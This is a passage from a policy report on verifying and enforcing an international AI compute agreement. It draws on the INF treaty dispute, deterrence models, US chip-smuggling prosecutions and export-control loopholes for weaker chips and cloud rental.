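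According to Coats, the tests began in the late 2000s and finished by 2015. The United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States gave Russia the names of the companies involved, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling the dispute.

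Russia denied everything and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with parts of its missile defences in Europe, which Washington denied. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reported that the American official Christopher Ford publicly named the missile in November 2017. According to Coats, Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Ford named it, and insisted that its range was legal.

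On 4 December 2018 the United States, backed by its NATO allies, gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, according to RFE/RL (2018). In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile and said its range was 480 km. The United States suspended its obligations in February and left the treaty in August, six years after first raising the matter.

At the January briefing, the general in charge of Russia's missile forces said that every test of a surface-to-surface missile at the site between 2008 and 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed under the treaty's limit. Russia could instead have said that the long flights were tests of a missile for ships. The general's statement changed the dispute into a disagreement about a fact that tracking data could settle. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, argued in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) that Washington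 now had to say explicitly where Russia was wrong.

Coats's statement contained no tracking data, so outsiders had to weigh one government's word against the other's. The American account is more detailed, and Russia's is less credible because it changed. But outsiders could not check the evidence for themselves, whereas visitors to Krasnoyarsk could walk around the building.

An enforcer has good reason to withhold proof of a violation. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected its violation. In 1979, Graybeal called Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating. A defector can test an enforcer's monitoring by committing an ambiguous act and then demanding the evidence, and a full answer would show it how the act was detected.

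Delay also cost more than it had at Krasnoyarsk. By late 2018, Coats said, Russia had fielded several battalions with the missile.

### How much a suspicious sign proves

Most odd events have innocent causes, so even a good warning sign is often wrong. Suppose 1% of odd events are violations, and a certain sign appears in 90% of violations and 5% of innocent cases. Out of 10,000 odd events, 100 are violations, and 90 of them show the sign. The other 9,900 are innocent, and 495 of them show it too. The chance that an event with the sign is a violation is therefore:

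90 ÷ (90 + 495) = 15%

A second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, would appear in 81 of the 90 violations and about 25 of the 495 innocent cases. The probability of a violation would then rise to 81 out of about 106, or about 77%. A third such sign would raise it to 98%.

This works only if the signs are independent, meaning that an innocent event with one sign is no more likely than any other innocent event to have the next. If half of the innocent events with the first sign also have the second, because both signs have the same cause, the probability after two signs is only about 25%. At Krasnoyarsk, the radar's distance from the border and the gap it filled both followed from the choice of site, so they were weaker evidence than two independent signs would have been.

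The share of odd events that are violations matters as much as the signs. If that share were 10%, a single sign would raise the probability of a violation to 67%. The commission's record suggests the share was low in the 1970s. Only two of the eight questions the United States raised involved clear breaches of agreed procedures. One was the late dismantling and the other was an inaccurate report about launchers at a test range, and neither mattered militarily. Intelligence analysts had discarded weaker suspicions before the United States raised these eight questions.

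A missing sign is also evidence. If an event shows the first sign, the probability that it is a violation is 15%. If the second sign, which 90% of violations would produce, is absent, that probability falls to about 2%. A defector can therefore make a violation look much less likely by suppressing one expected sign.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

How sure should an enforcer be before it punishes? Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, built a model of this problem with cyberattacks in mind. A defender sees a signal that may or may not mean that one of several parties has attacked it. If it punishes a guilty party it gains y, a number between 0 and 1. If it punishes an innocent one it gains y but also bears a cost of 1. It therefore punishes only when:

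probability of guilt > 1 − y

If y is a quarter, the defender must be more than 75% sure. In the example above, two independent signs would barely be enough, and one would be far from enough.

Each attacker compares its gain with the *extra* risk of punishment that attacking brings, so false alarms weaken deterrence here too. The defender can also miss an attack or blame the wrong party. In 1998, for example, American investigators at first blamed Iraq for an intrusion into military computers, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

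In the model, deterrence always improves when the defender raises fewer false alarms or detects and correctly attributes more attacks. Better detection also helps if it makes the attacker no harder to identify. The defender is also better off missing an attack than blaming it on the wrong party.

Other improvements can backfire, as an example with a single suspect shows. The defender gets an alarm in 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there is no attack. It punishes only if it is at least 50% sure that the suspect attacked. The suspect's gain from attacking is a third as large as its loss from being punished. In the model's equilibrium, the suspect attacks a quarter of the time and the defender punishes it after two-thirds of alarms.

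The defender then discovers a mark that proves guilt and appears in a quarter of attacks. Although the defender has strictly better information, the suspect now attacks a third of the time. An alarm without the mark is weaker evidence of an attack than before, because a real attack might have left the mark. The defender therefore punishes only a third of these alarms, and the mark appears too rarely to make up for the reduced punishment.

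In a compute agreement, the mark of a violation might be an entry in a chip's log, which sometimes records a forbidden run. If inspectors found no such entry, they would be more willing to dismiss a strange power reading, and a defector who knew this would have less to fear.

Better detection can also backfire when there are several suspects. In Baliga and colleagues' example, Iran is the defender and punishes an attack only when it is more than 75% sure who carried it out. At first it misses a third of all attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, but so do half of the Saudi ones. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran punishes in both cases.

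Now suppose Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops punishing those. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks at every opportunity. That makes an attack that looks Israeli only 62% likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops punishing those too. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, so Iran deters no attacks even though it detects more than before.

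The second example applies when an enforcer seizes diverted chips but cannot tell which of several governments arranged the shipment. At a declared data centre, the operator is known, and the question is whether a violation happened, as in the first example.

A defender can avoid much of this harm by fixing its response in advance. Suppose the defender in the single-suspect example commits to keep punishing after every alarm with the mark and after two-thirds of alarms without it. Attacking would then add about 42 percentage points to the suspect's risk of punishment, which outweighs its gain of a third, so it would never attack. But every remaining alarm would be false, and the defender would punish an innocent party one time in six. Baliga and colleagues find that under the best policy, the defender punishes more after some signals and may punish less after the most ambiguous ones.

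They also find that adding a milder penalty can weaken deterrence, because an unsure defender will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. This would not have applied to Britain, France and Germany in 2020. They were not going to restore the UN sanctions on Iran at that stage, so the alternative to a milder penalty was no penalty.

The model leaves out some features of a compute agreement. Its attackers already know how good the defender's detection is, so they have no reason to test it. It also assumes that the defender wants to punish once it is sure enough, but the Iran case shows that this is not always true.

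### Ambiguous acts at a data centre

Four acts that inspectors would probably meet under a compute agreement have both an innocent and a guilty explanation.

| What the enforcer sees | Innocent explanation | Violation | Evidence that would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large cluster declared for running models | It serves many users | It trains a model above the threshold | Data traffic between chips, records of user demand, reruns of sampled work |
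| A delayed inspection | Safety rules or a customer's confidential data | Staff are moving chips or deleting records | Cameras and seals at the exits, power readings during the delay |
| A surge in power use | Hot weather, hardware tests or a busy week | An undeclared training run | Separate meters for chips and cooling, how long the surge lasts |
| A late declaration of new chips | Slow paperwork | The owner used the chips before declaring them | Factory and delivery dates, logs of first use, whether the owner reported the delay unprompted |

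The cluster is the closest parallel to Krasnoyarsk, because the same hardware can train models or run them. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data continuously. Chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups, and their workload rises and falls with demand. An expensive network joining the whole cluster would therefore be hard to explain if the operator only meant to run models, just as the radar's location was hard to explain if it only tracked satellites.

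This sign is not conclusive. Much training today uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Generating those attempts looks much like serving users. Rerunning a sample of the declared work is a better check, if the operator cannot choose the sample.

A delay matters more at a data centre than it did at the Siberian radar, which nobody could have hidden in a week. A large site could pass MIRI's training limit within days, so inspectors need to know what happens inside while they wait at the gate. The operator can hide much less during the delay if it lets inspectors seal the exits and read the power meters. An operator with a genuine safety problem has little reason to refuse this, so a refusal would suggest that the problem is an excuse.

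Power readings are a poor way to detect small forbidden runs. A run on 320 H100s would draw about 0.3 megawatts, or 3% of the load at a 10-megawatt site, and cooling on a hot day could easily change the total by more than that. Metering the chips separately would exclude cooling from the reading. The length of an increase in power use would also help distinguish a run from innocent causes, since a heatwave or a hardware test is unlikely to last the three months that such a run would take.

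The most useful evidence about a late declaration is often whether it came before anyone asked. The Soviet Union reported that it was behind schedule in dismantling missile launchers before Washington raised the matter. An owner who declares chips only after inspectors have requested the manufacturer's delivery records deserves much less trust.

An enforcer should be careful about adding these signs together. One innocent delivery of new chips could lead to a late declaration, a surge in power use while engineers test the hardware, and a request to postpone an inspection until the tests are done. The three signs together would then be only slightly stronger evidence of a violation than one. A delivery record from the manufacturer or a report from an employee would add more, because neither depends on what the operator chooses to show.

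## Chip shipments through intermediaries

Selling chips to a middleman is another act that can have an innocent explanation. The paperwork names a lawful buyer, and the seller may notice nothing wrong unless someone checks where the chips went. US prosecutors have taken several such sales to court since 2025, and their filings describe how smugglers responded when an inspector or compliance office got in their way. The filings give the prosecutors' account, and a guilty plea by one person doesn't settle the case against anyone else.

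### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China. Alan Hao Hsu, who owned the Houston company Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

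The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court papers. Hsu's first order was for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips. Hao Global bought them from the computer maker Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November 2024 a courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without being stopped. If every board was full, the shipment held 480 H100s. That many chips would take about 60 days to complete the training run that MIRI's draft forbids.

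The next order, in January 2025, was for 300 boards with 2,400 chips, at $55.6 million. This time the customer was a Hong Kong logistics company, and Hsu told Lenovo that the user was an AI company in Thailand. He and Lenovo split the order into three parts, the first of 32 boards. In February, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security detained those boards in Atlanta. They were worth about $6 million at the order's average price. Splitting the order limited what the network could lose in one detention and let it find out whether the route was safe before most of the goods moved. But buyers also split large orders for ordinary commercial reasons, so the split does not show that anyone was testing the route.

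After Atlanta, the network changed its route and packaging. It sent chips to warehouses around New York, where, prosecutors allege, workers directed by Fanyue Gong covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. According to investigators, who found five such shipments, the network then declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably on their way to China.

The scheme ended after agents received a tip in early May 2025 about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover officer and quietly removed the chips, and the network apparently believed thieves had taken them. On 20 May someone linked to the Hong Kong company offered the undercover officer $1 million for the chips' return. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Chinese IT company, then organised a team to inspect the chips. The money went to an account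 the government controlled, and the next day agents detained the chips as the network's trucks came to collect them.

After the Atlanta interception, the network knew that agents were watching and changed its methods within weeks. In New Jersey, the agents concealed the interception, so the network drew the wrong conclusion and exposed more of its members. An enforcer can therefore make a test less informative by delaying its visible response. However, a secret seizure deters nobody until the enforcer reveals it, and the public learned of the New Jersey seizure seven months later. The agents also depended on an informant, without whom the relabelled shipments might have continued.

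Hsu's plea covers only his own conduct. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and in early 2026 they were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), published on 1 December, still described the relabelling as an allegation. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, less than a third of the value of the goods involved. It announced the case on the same day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

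### Replica servers in a warehouse

The Supermicro case involves far more money and, if the allegations are true, insiders at the seller. Supermicro (Super Micro Computer) is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors have not charged the company, whose chief executive says the defendants deceived it too.

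The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. The defendants and the company's executives allegedly produced false documents naming the company as the user, then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers were sent to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025. That is equivalent to roughly 16,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, although some of the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

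Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* and EconoTimes draw on the indictment to describe how the defendants allegedly dealt with each check.

| Check | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff put shipments on hold as orders grew | Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds removed |
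| Reviewers considered whether the buyer had room for so many servers | False leases suggested that it had enough data-centre space |
| Company auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025 | Conspirators had put out non-working replicas, and Chang had arranged for a "friendly" auditor |
| The Commerce Department inspected the servers in December 2025 | Sun and another broker moved serial-number stickers onto replicas, and Sun posed as a law firm's assistant |

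Each of these checks relied on something the buyer could supply, such as a lease, a box or a sticker. The August audit was precise but badly misleading, because an accountant comparing 2,107 servers on the books with 2,107 in the warehouse would have found nothing missing. A compute agreement that relied on counting labelled boxes would have the same weakness. An inspector can detect a replica by switching the server on and reading the chip's identity electronically.

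Prosecutors say the scheme became "more brazen over time", which would fit salami tactics. The compliance holds are more informative, because they mean that someone noticed the problem and the shipments resumed anyway. If the allegations are right, the defendants learned that they could overcome the company's checks, which would give them a better reason to be bold than believing nobody was looking.

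However, the rush in spring 2025 may have had another cause. From 15 May, the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for chips sent to most of Southeast Asia, and the government announced only two days earlier that it was withdrawing the rule. Buyers who expected the route to close had reason to hurry, regardless of what they had learned about enforcement.

The Commerce Department inspected the warehouse seven months after the busiest weeks, too late to recover those servers. But surveillance cameras had recorded people preparing the replicas, which gave prosecutors better evidence than an empty warehouse would have.

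Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts included conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He must give information and testimony if prosecutors want it, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains a fugitive.

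### Megaspeed and a change of buyer

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one in the same case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), it adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to divert servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is not a defendant, but Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) called this the Trump administration's most definitive allegation against it so far.

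Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. Shao allegedly financed purchases and arranged shipment to China, where the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the military.

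Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after the server maker's hold. Prosecutors say that in July Liaw urged Shao to order another 256 servers.

A company that refuses a sale protects itself, but it also gives the buyer a fast and nearly free test result. A buyer who learns that its name led to the refusal can send the same order under a different one. Refusals would be more useful if companies also had to report them to an enforcer, which could look for similar orders from new customers and warn other sellers. In this case, two companies made their decisions about the same buyer four months apart, and a shared register could have shortened that gap.

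These allegations are untested. Shao, who is believed to be in China, has not appeared in court. Megaspeed says that its business is legitimate and that it is conducting an internal inquiry. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips, but promised to investigate further.

### A chip order that reached Huawei

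Besides smuggling finished chips, a defector can use a front company to order them from the manufacturer. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs. US rules have barred it since 2020 from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company, without a licence. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware maker Bitmain, was under no such ban when it ordered from TSMC, so it looked like an ordinary customer.

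In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. TSMC informed the US government. Reuters reported that the chip matched one Sophgo had ordered, and that TSMC had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

By then TSMC had made nearly three million of the chips, according to an estimate by Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, a US policy institute. That is about 400 times as many as the Gatekeeper network ordered, though each is less powerful than an H100. A diversion at the factory can be so much larger because no one has to hide individual boxes. The defector needs only one false statement about who the design is for, and the factory then ships the chips openly.

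The US government acted within months. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop sending certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put the customer, Sophgo, on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies named. TSMC was still under investigation in April 2025, when Reuters reported that it might have to pay $1 billion or more, because the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions.

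The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. It also requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips. If the government has not approved or authorised the chip's designer, the factory has to overcome that presumption in one of a few ways. The Bureau narrowed those ways in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

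This presumption shifts the burden of proof that the United States faced with Russia's missile. The customer or factory has to show a lawful purpose before production, so the enforcer doesn't have to prove an unlawful one. A compute agreement could apply the same principle at the few factories that can make advanced chips. Some of the burden would fall on honest designers, who would wait longer or need a trusted company to package their chips.

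### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable total for AI chips smuggled to China. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports and sellers' accounts, since no official count of arrivals exists. The low end of their range is little more than the Gatekeeper network tried to buy, while the high end would require many operations the size of the alleged Supermicro scheme.

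Epoch AI's count attributes about 1.1 million chips to China without naming the owners. Some of those owners may have bought their chips lawfully, so the count is not an estimate of smuggling. It does show that the available records could miss large diversions.

Court cases give only a minimum estimate of smuggling, and new ones keep appearing. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). These cases could mean that smuggling is growing or that investigators are finding more of it.

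How much these shipments matter depends on the compute agreement's limit. The table is based on the assumption that each group of chips consists of H100s running together at 40% of peak speed.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP (Miotti's and Aguirre's ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 480 (Gatekeeper's first order) | 60 days | 165 years |
| 7,000 (all Gatekeeper orders) | 4 days | 11 years |
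| 16,000 (alleged Supermicro diversion, spring 2025) | 2 days | 5 years |
| 140,000 (CNAS median for 2024) | 5 hours | 7 months |

The last row overstates the danger, because smuggled chips go to many buyers, who would have to pool and connect them. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Heim also thought schemes like Gatekeeper were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading developers use, but he pointed out that research institutes and military users can work with far fewer. An enforcer could tolerate a ring like Gatekeeper for some time under the higher limits, but under MIRI's limit even the ring's first successful shipment would be serious.

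### Officers and licences

Few people check shipments abroad. According to the 2025 CNAS report, the Commerce Department had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has lost staff steadily since the start of 2025, and in January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological advances.

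Suppose a region has 1,000 companies that import advanced chips, and one officer can visit two a week. At about 100 visits a year, each importer faces a 10% chance of a visit. In the inspection game, the penalty must then be more than nine times the gain to deter a violation. If replicas or false papers fool the officer on half the visits, the chance of being caught falls to 5% and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. Training the officer to spot every fake would restore the 10% chance, as would hiring a second officer without that training.

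A licence requirement lets the Bureau check a sale without sending anyone. Before November 2026, much of the trade with Southeast Asia needed no licence. In a Los Angeles prosecution, exporters labelled shipments for Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time. The paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left, so an officer at an American port would have had to suspect the buyer to stop the goods.

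The November rule requires a licence for both destinations and three other countries, and restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, and that the rule aims to close a route through data centres in third countries. The licence requirement lets the government see the proposed buyer before the chips leave. Company-1's purchases would probably have needed approval if it had no American parent.

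The earlier cases reveal gaps in the new requirement. Its list of five countries omits Japan, where the company that allegedly ordered for Megaspeed was based. It also exempts buyers with American parent companies, and Hsu's first cover story was that the user was American. Licence officers also review documents supplied by the applicant, and almost every case involved false documents. Licences therefore work best with visits, because an application gives the inspector a named buyer, an address and a number of chips to check.

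### What smugglers reveal when they only want money

The obvious objection to treating these cases as tests is that the smugglers wanted to make money. When the Gatekeeper network's chips disappeared from the New Jersey warehouse, it offered $1 million to get them back. A defector interested only in how the authorities would react could have abandoned them. The public accounts of the two cases don't show that a government sent the defendants to probe American enforcement.

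Motive affects which penalties work. A smuggler seeking profit stops when the trade loses money. If it buys chips for $100 and sells them for $150, it breaks even when it loses one shipment in three, so an enforcer that catches more than that will drive it out, even without fines. Hao Global faces a maximum fine of twice its gross gain. By similar arithmetic, a company that feared nothing but such a fine would be deterred only if it thought its chance of being caught was above a third. Hsu also faced up to ten years in prison, which is probably the stronger deterrent. A state that wanted the chips, or information about enforcement, could continue at a loss.

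Even shipments made for profit provide information about enforcement, and the buyer's government may be better placed to use it than the enforcer. The enforcer knows about the shipments it stops but seldom about those that arrive, while buyers know about both. Suppose a government asks its companies and learns that 20 shipments arrived and none went missing. If the chance of interception were the same each time, the government could be about 95% confident that this chance was below 14%. An enforcer that had seized one shipment would not know whether it had caught one in two or one in a hundred.

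A state can also learn from prosecutions, because the court papers in these cases describe how agents became suspicious, how long they waited and which checks the defendants allegedly got past. A public trial needs this detail, which also helps to deter other smugglers. But it gives a state much of the kind of information Russia sought when it kept asking how the United States had detected its missile tests. Prosecutors can limit the damage by relying on evidence that reveals little about their methods, such as the surveillance footage in the Supermicro case or the testimony of a defendant who has pleaded guilty.

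Chip smuggling through intermediaries mostly shows a state how well shipments are detected. It shows less about resolve against another government, because a broker's prison sentence is poor evidence of whether Washington would accept the consequences of punishing Beijing. Smuggling cases may also be a misleading guide to detection, since smugglers choose the easiest goods and routes. A state planning a secret cluster would need many more chips, along with cooling, power and engineers, which are harder to hide than a pallet.

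The court papers do not show China collecting smugglers' results or using them in this way. But China would not need a spying operation to do so, because Chinese companies are the customers. Under a compute agreement, a member state would have to give the enforcer its customs and delivery records, and the enforcer could compare the chips that left the factory with those that arrived. A state that withheld the records would keep its advantage, but every other member could see that it had breached the agreement.

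## Lawful workarounds: weaker chips and rented computing power

A company can obey a rule and still supply much of what the rule was meant to withhold, for instance by selling a chip just below the limit. Unlike smuggling, this breaks no rule, so the enforcer has no violation to punish, but it can rewrite the rule. Workarounds like this test the rule's scope, because anyone watching can see whether the enforcer closes the gap and how long it takes.

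### Chips built to fit under the limit

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security published its first broad controls on AI chips. A chip bound for China needed a licence if its processing performance (speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers) was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a processing performance of about 4,990 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

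Because the controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, a designer could avoid them by weakening either one. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing performance unchanged. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in early 2023. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's test and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

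Slower links between chips delay training, but engineers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, that comes to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit in MIRI's draft.

The US revised its rules in October 2023 because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new rules dropped link speed as a criterion. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip's "performance density" (performance divided by area in square millimetres) reached 5.92. Without the density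 test, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips in place of one large one.

The agency also created a band just below these limits, in which an exporter could sell chips to China only after notifying the agency, which then had 25 days to review the sale with other departments. The band covered chips with a performance between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A band like this gives an enforcer early warning of products designed to fall just below the limits.

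Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below the band as well. Its performance was 2,368, about 1% under the 2,400 mark, and its area about 814 square millimetres:

2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

At that density, the chip would have fallen in the band if its performance had been 32 points higher. In December 2023, after the first reports of the H20, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia sold the H20 in China throughout 2024.

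The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was faster. Running a finished model depends heavily on how quickly memory can send data to the processor, so the H20 was well suited to serving users. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion.

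The US government then reversed itself. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had assured it they would grant licences to sell the H20 in China, and in August the company agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval of chips with almost nine times the H20's performance.

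In two and a half years, the United States changed its test for restricting chips from links between chips to processing, then to memory and links. If a compute agreement defined controlled chips by one or two numbers, manufacturers in member countries would probably design around them. If it counted total capacity in H100-equivalents, many weak chips would at least count as much as a few strong ones. But processing speed alone understates the capability of a chip like the H20, so inspectors would also need to agree on how to value memory and links.

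### Why an export rule misses a remote user

An export rule controls where a physical object goes. If a Malaysian company buys a chip and installs it in Malaysia, the chip has reached its declared destination. A customer in Shanghai can then log in over the internet, send code and data to the machine, and download a trained model without the chip leaving Malaysia.

Until November 2026, US export rules did not stop a data centre from renting a chip to a customer who could not lawfully have bought it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud service was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed that position in 2014.

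A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that China could send its computing work to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate such services.

Chinese companies have used this opening to get computing power abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases of hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server held eight chips as fast as the H100, the company could have passed MIRI's training limit in about 12 days. In November 2025 the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access in Jakarta to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which an Indonesian telecommunications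 company had bought.

The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that the practice had grown since the United States restricted the H20 in April. If that is right, restricting a weaker chip led Chinese companies to rent more computing power abroad. These reports rely partly on unnamed sources, and nobody has published a total for how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

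### Guidance, bills and the November 2026 rule

In May 2025, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on cloud services. It warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training an ordinary commercial model for a Chinese company, unless the exporter knew of such a purpose.

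Congress has separately considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a restricted chip much as it controls an export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The House sent another version to the Senate in January 2026 by a vote of 369 to 22. In June 2026 two House members introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said adversaries were "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would allow cloud providers to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

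The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule still regulates chips, but a chip's export now depends on whether the data centre receiving it supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as one. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after buying the chips, even if it had no part in the original export.

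The rule should catch arrangements on the scale of those reported in Malaysia and Jakarta, but a defector could still work below its threshold. A data centre that supplied 760 H100s to one Chinese customer would stay roughly at the threshold, and the customer could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about 38 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos a website shows its users. Companies train these systems on similar chips, so a customer can claim this use and an inspector has to check the claim.

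Developers can also easily bring home a model they trained abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule created an export category for model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model, but the November rule abolished it.

The three gaps stayed open for very different periods:

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower links (A800, H800) | October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
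| Performance just below the limits (H20) | November 2023 | April 2025, reopened under licence that summer | 17 months |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 | November 2026 | 49 months |

The delay in the first row is slightly too long, because the government applied the new limits to Nvidia about three weeks early. For rented chips, more than three years passed after the agency acknowledged the problem in print. Those rules were harder to draft, since the agency had to regulate foreign data centres and their customers, so a long delay does not by itself prove a lack of resolve.

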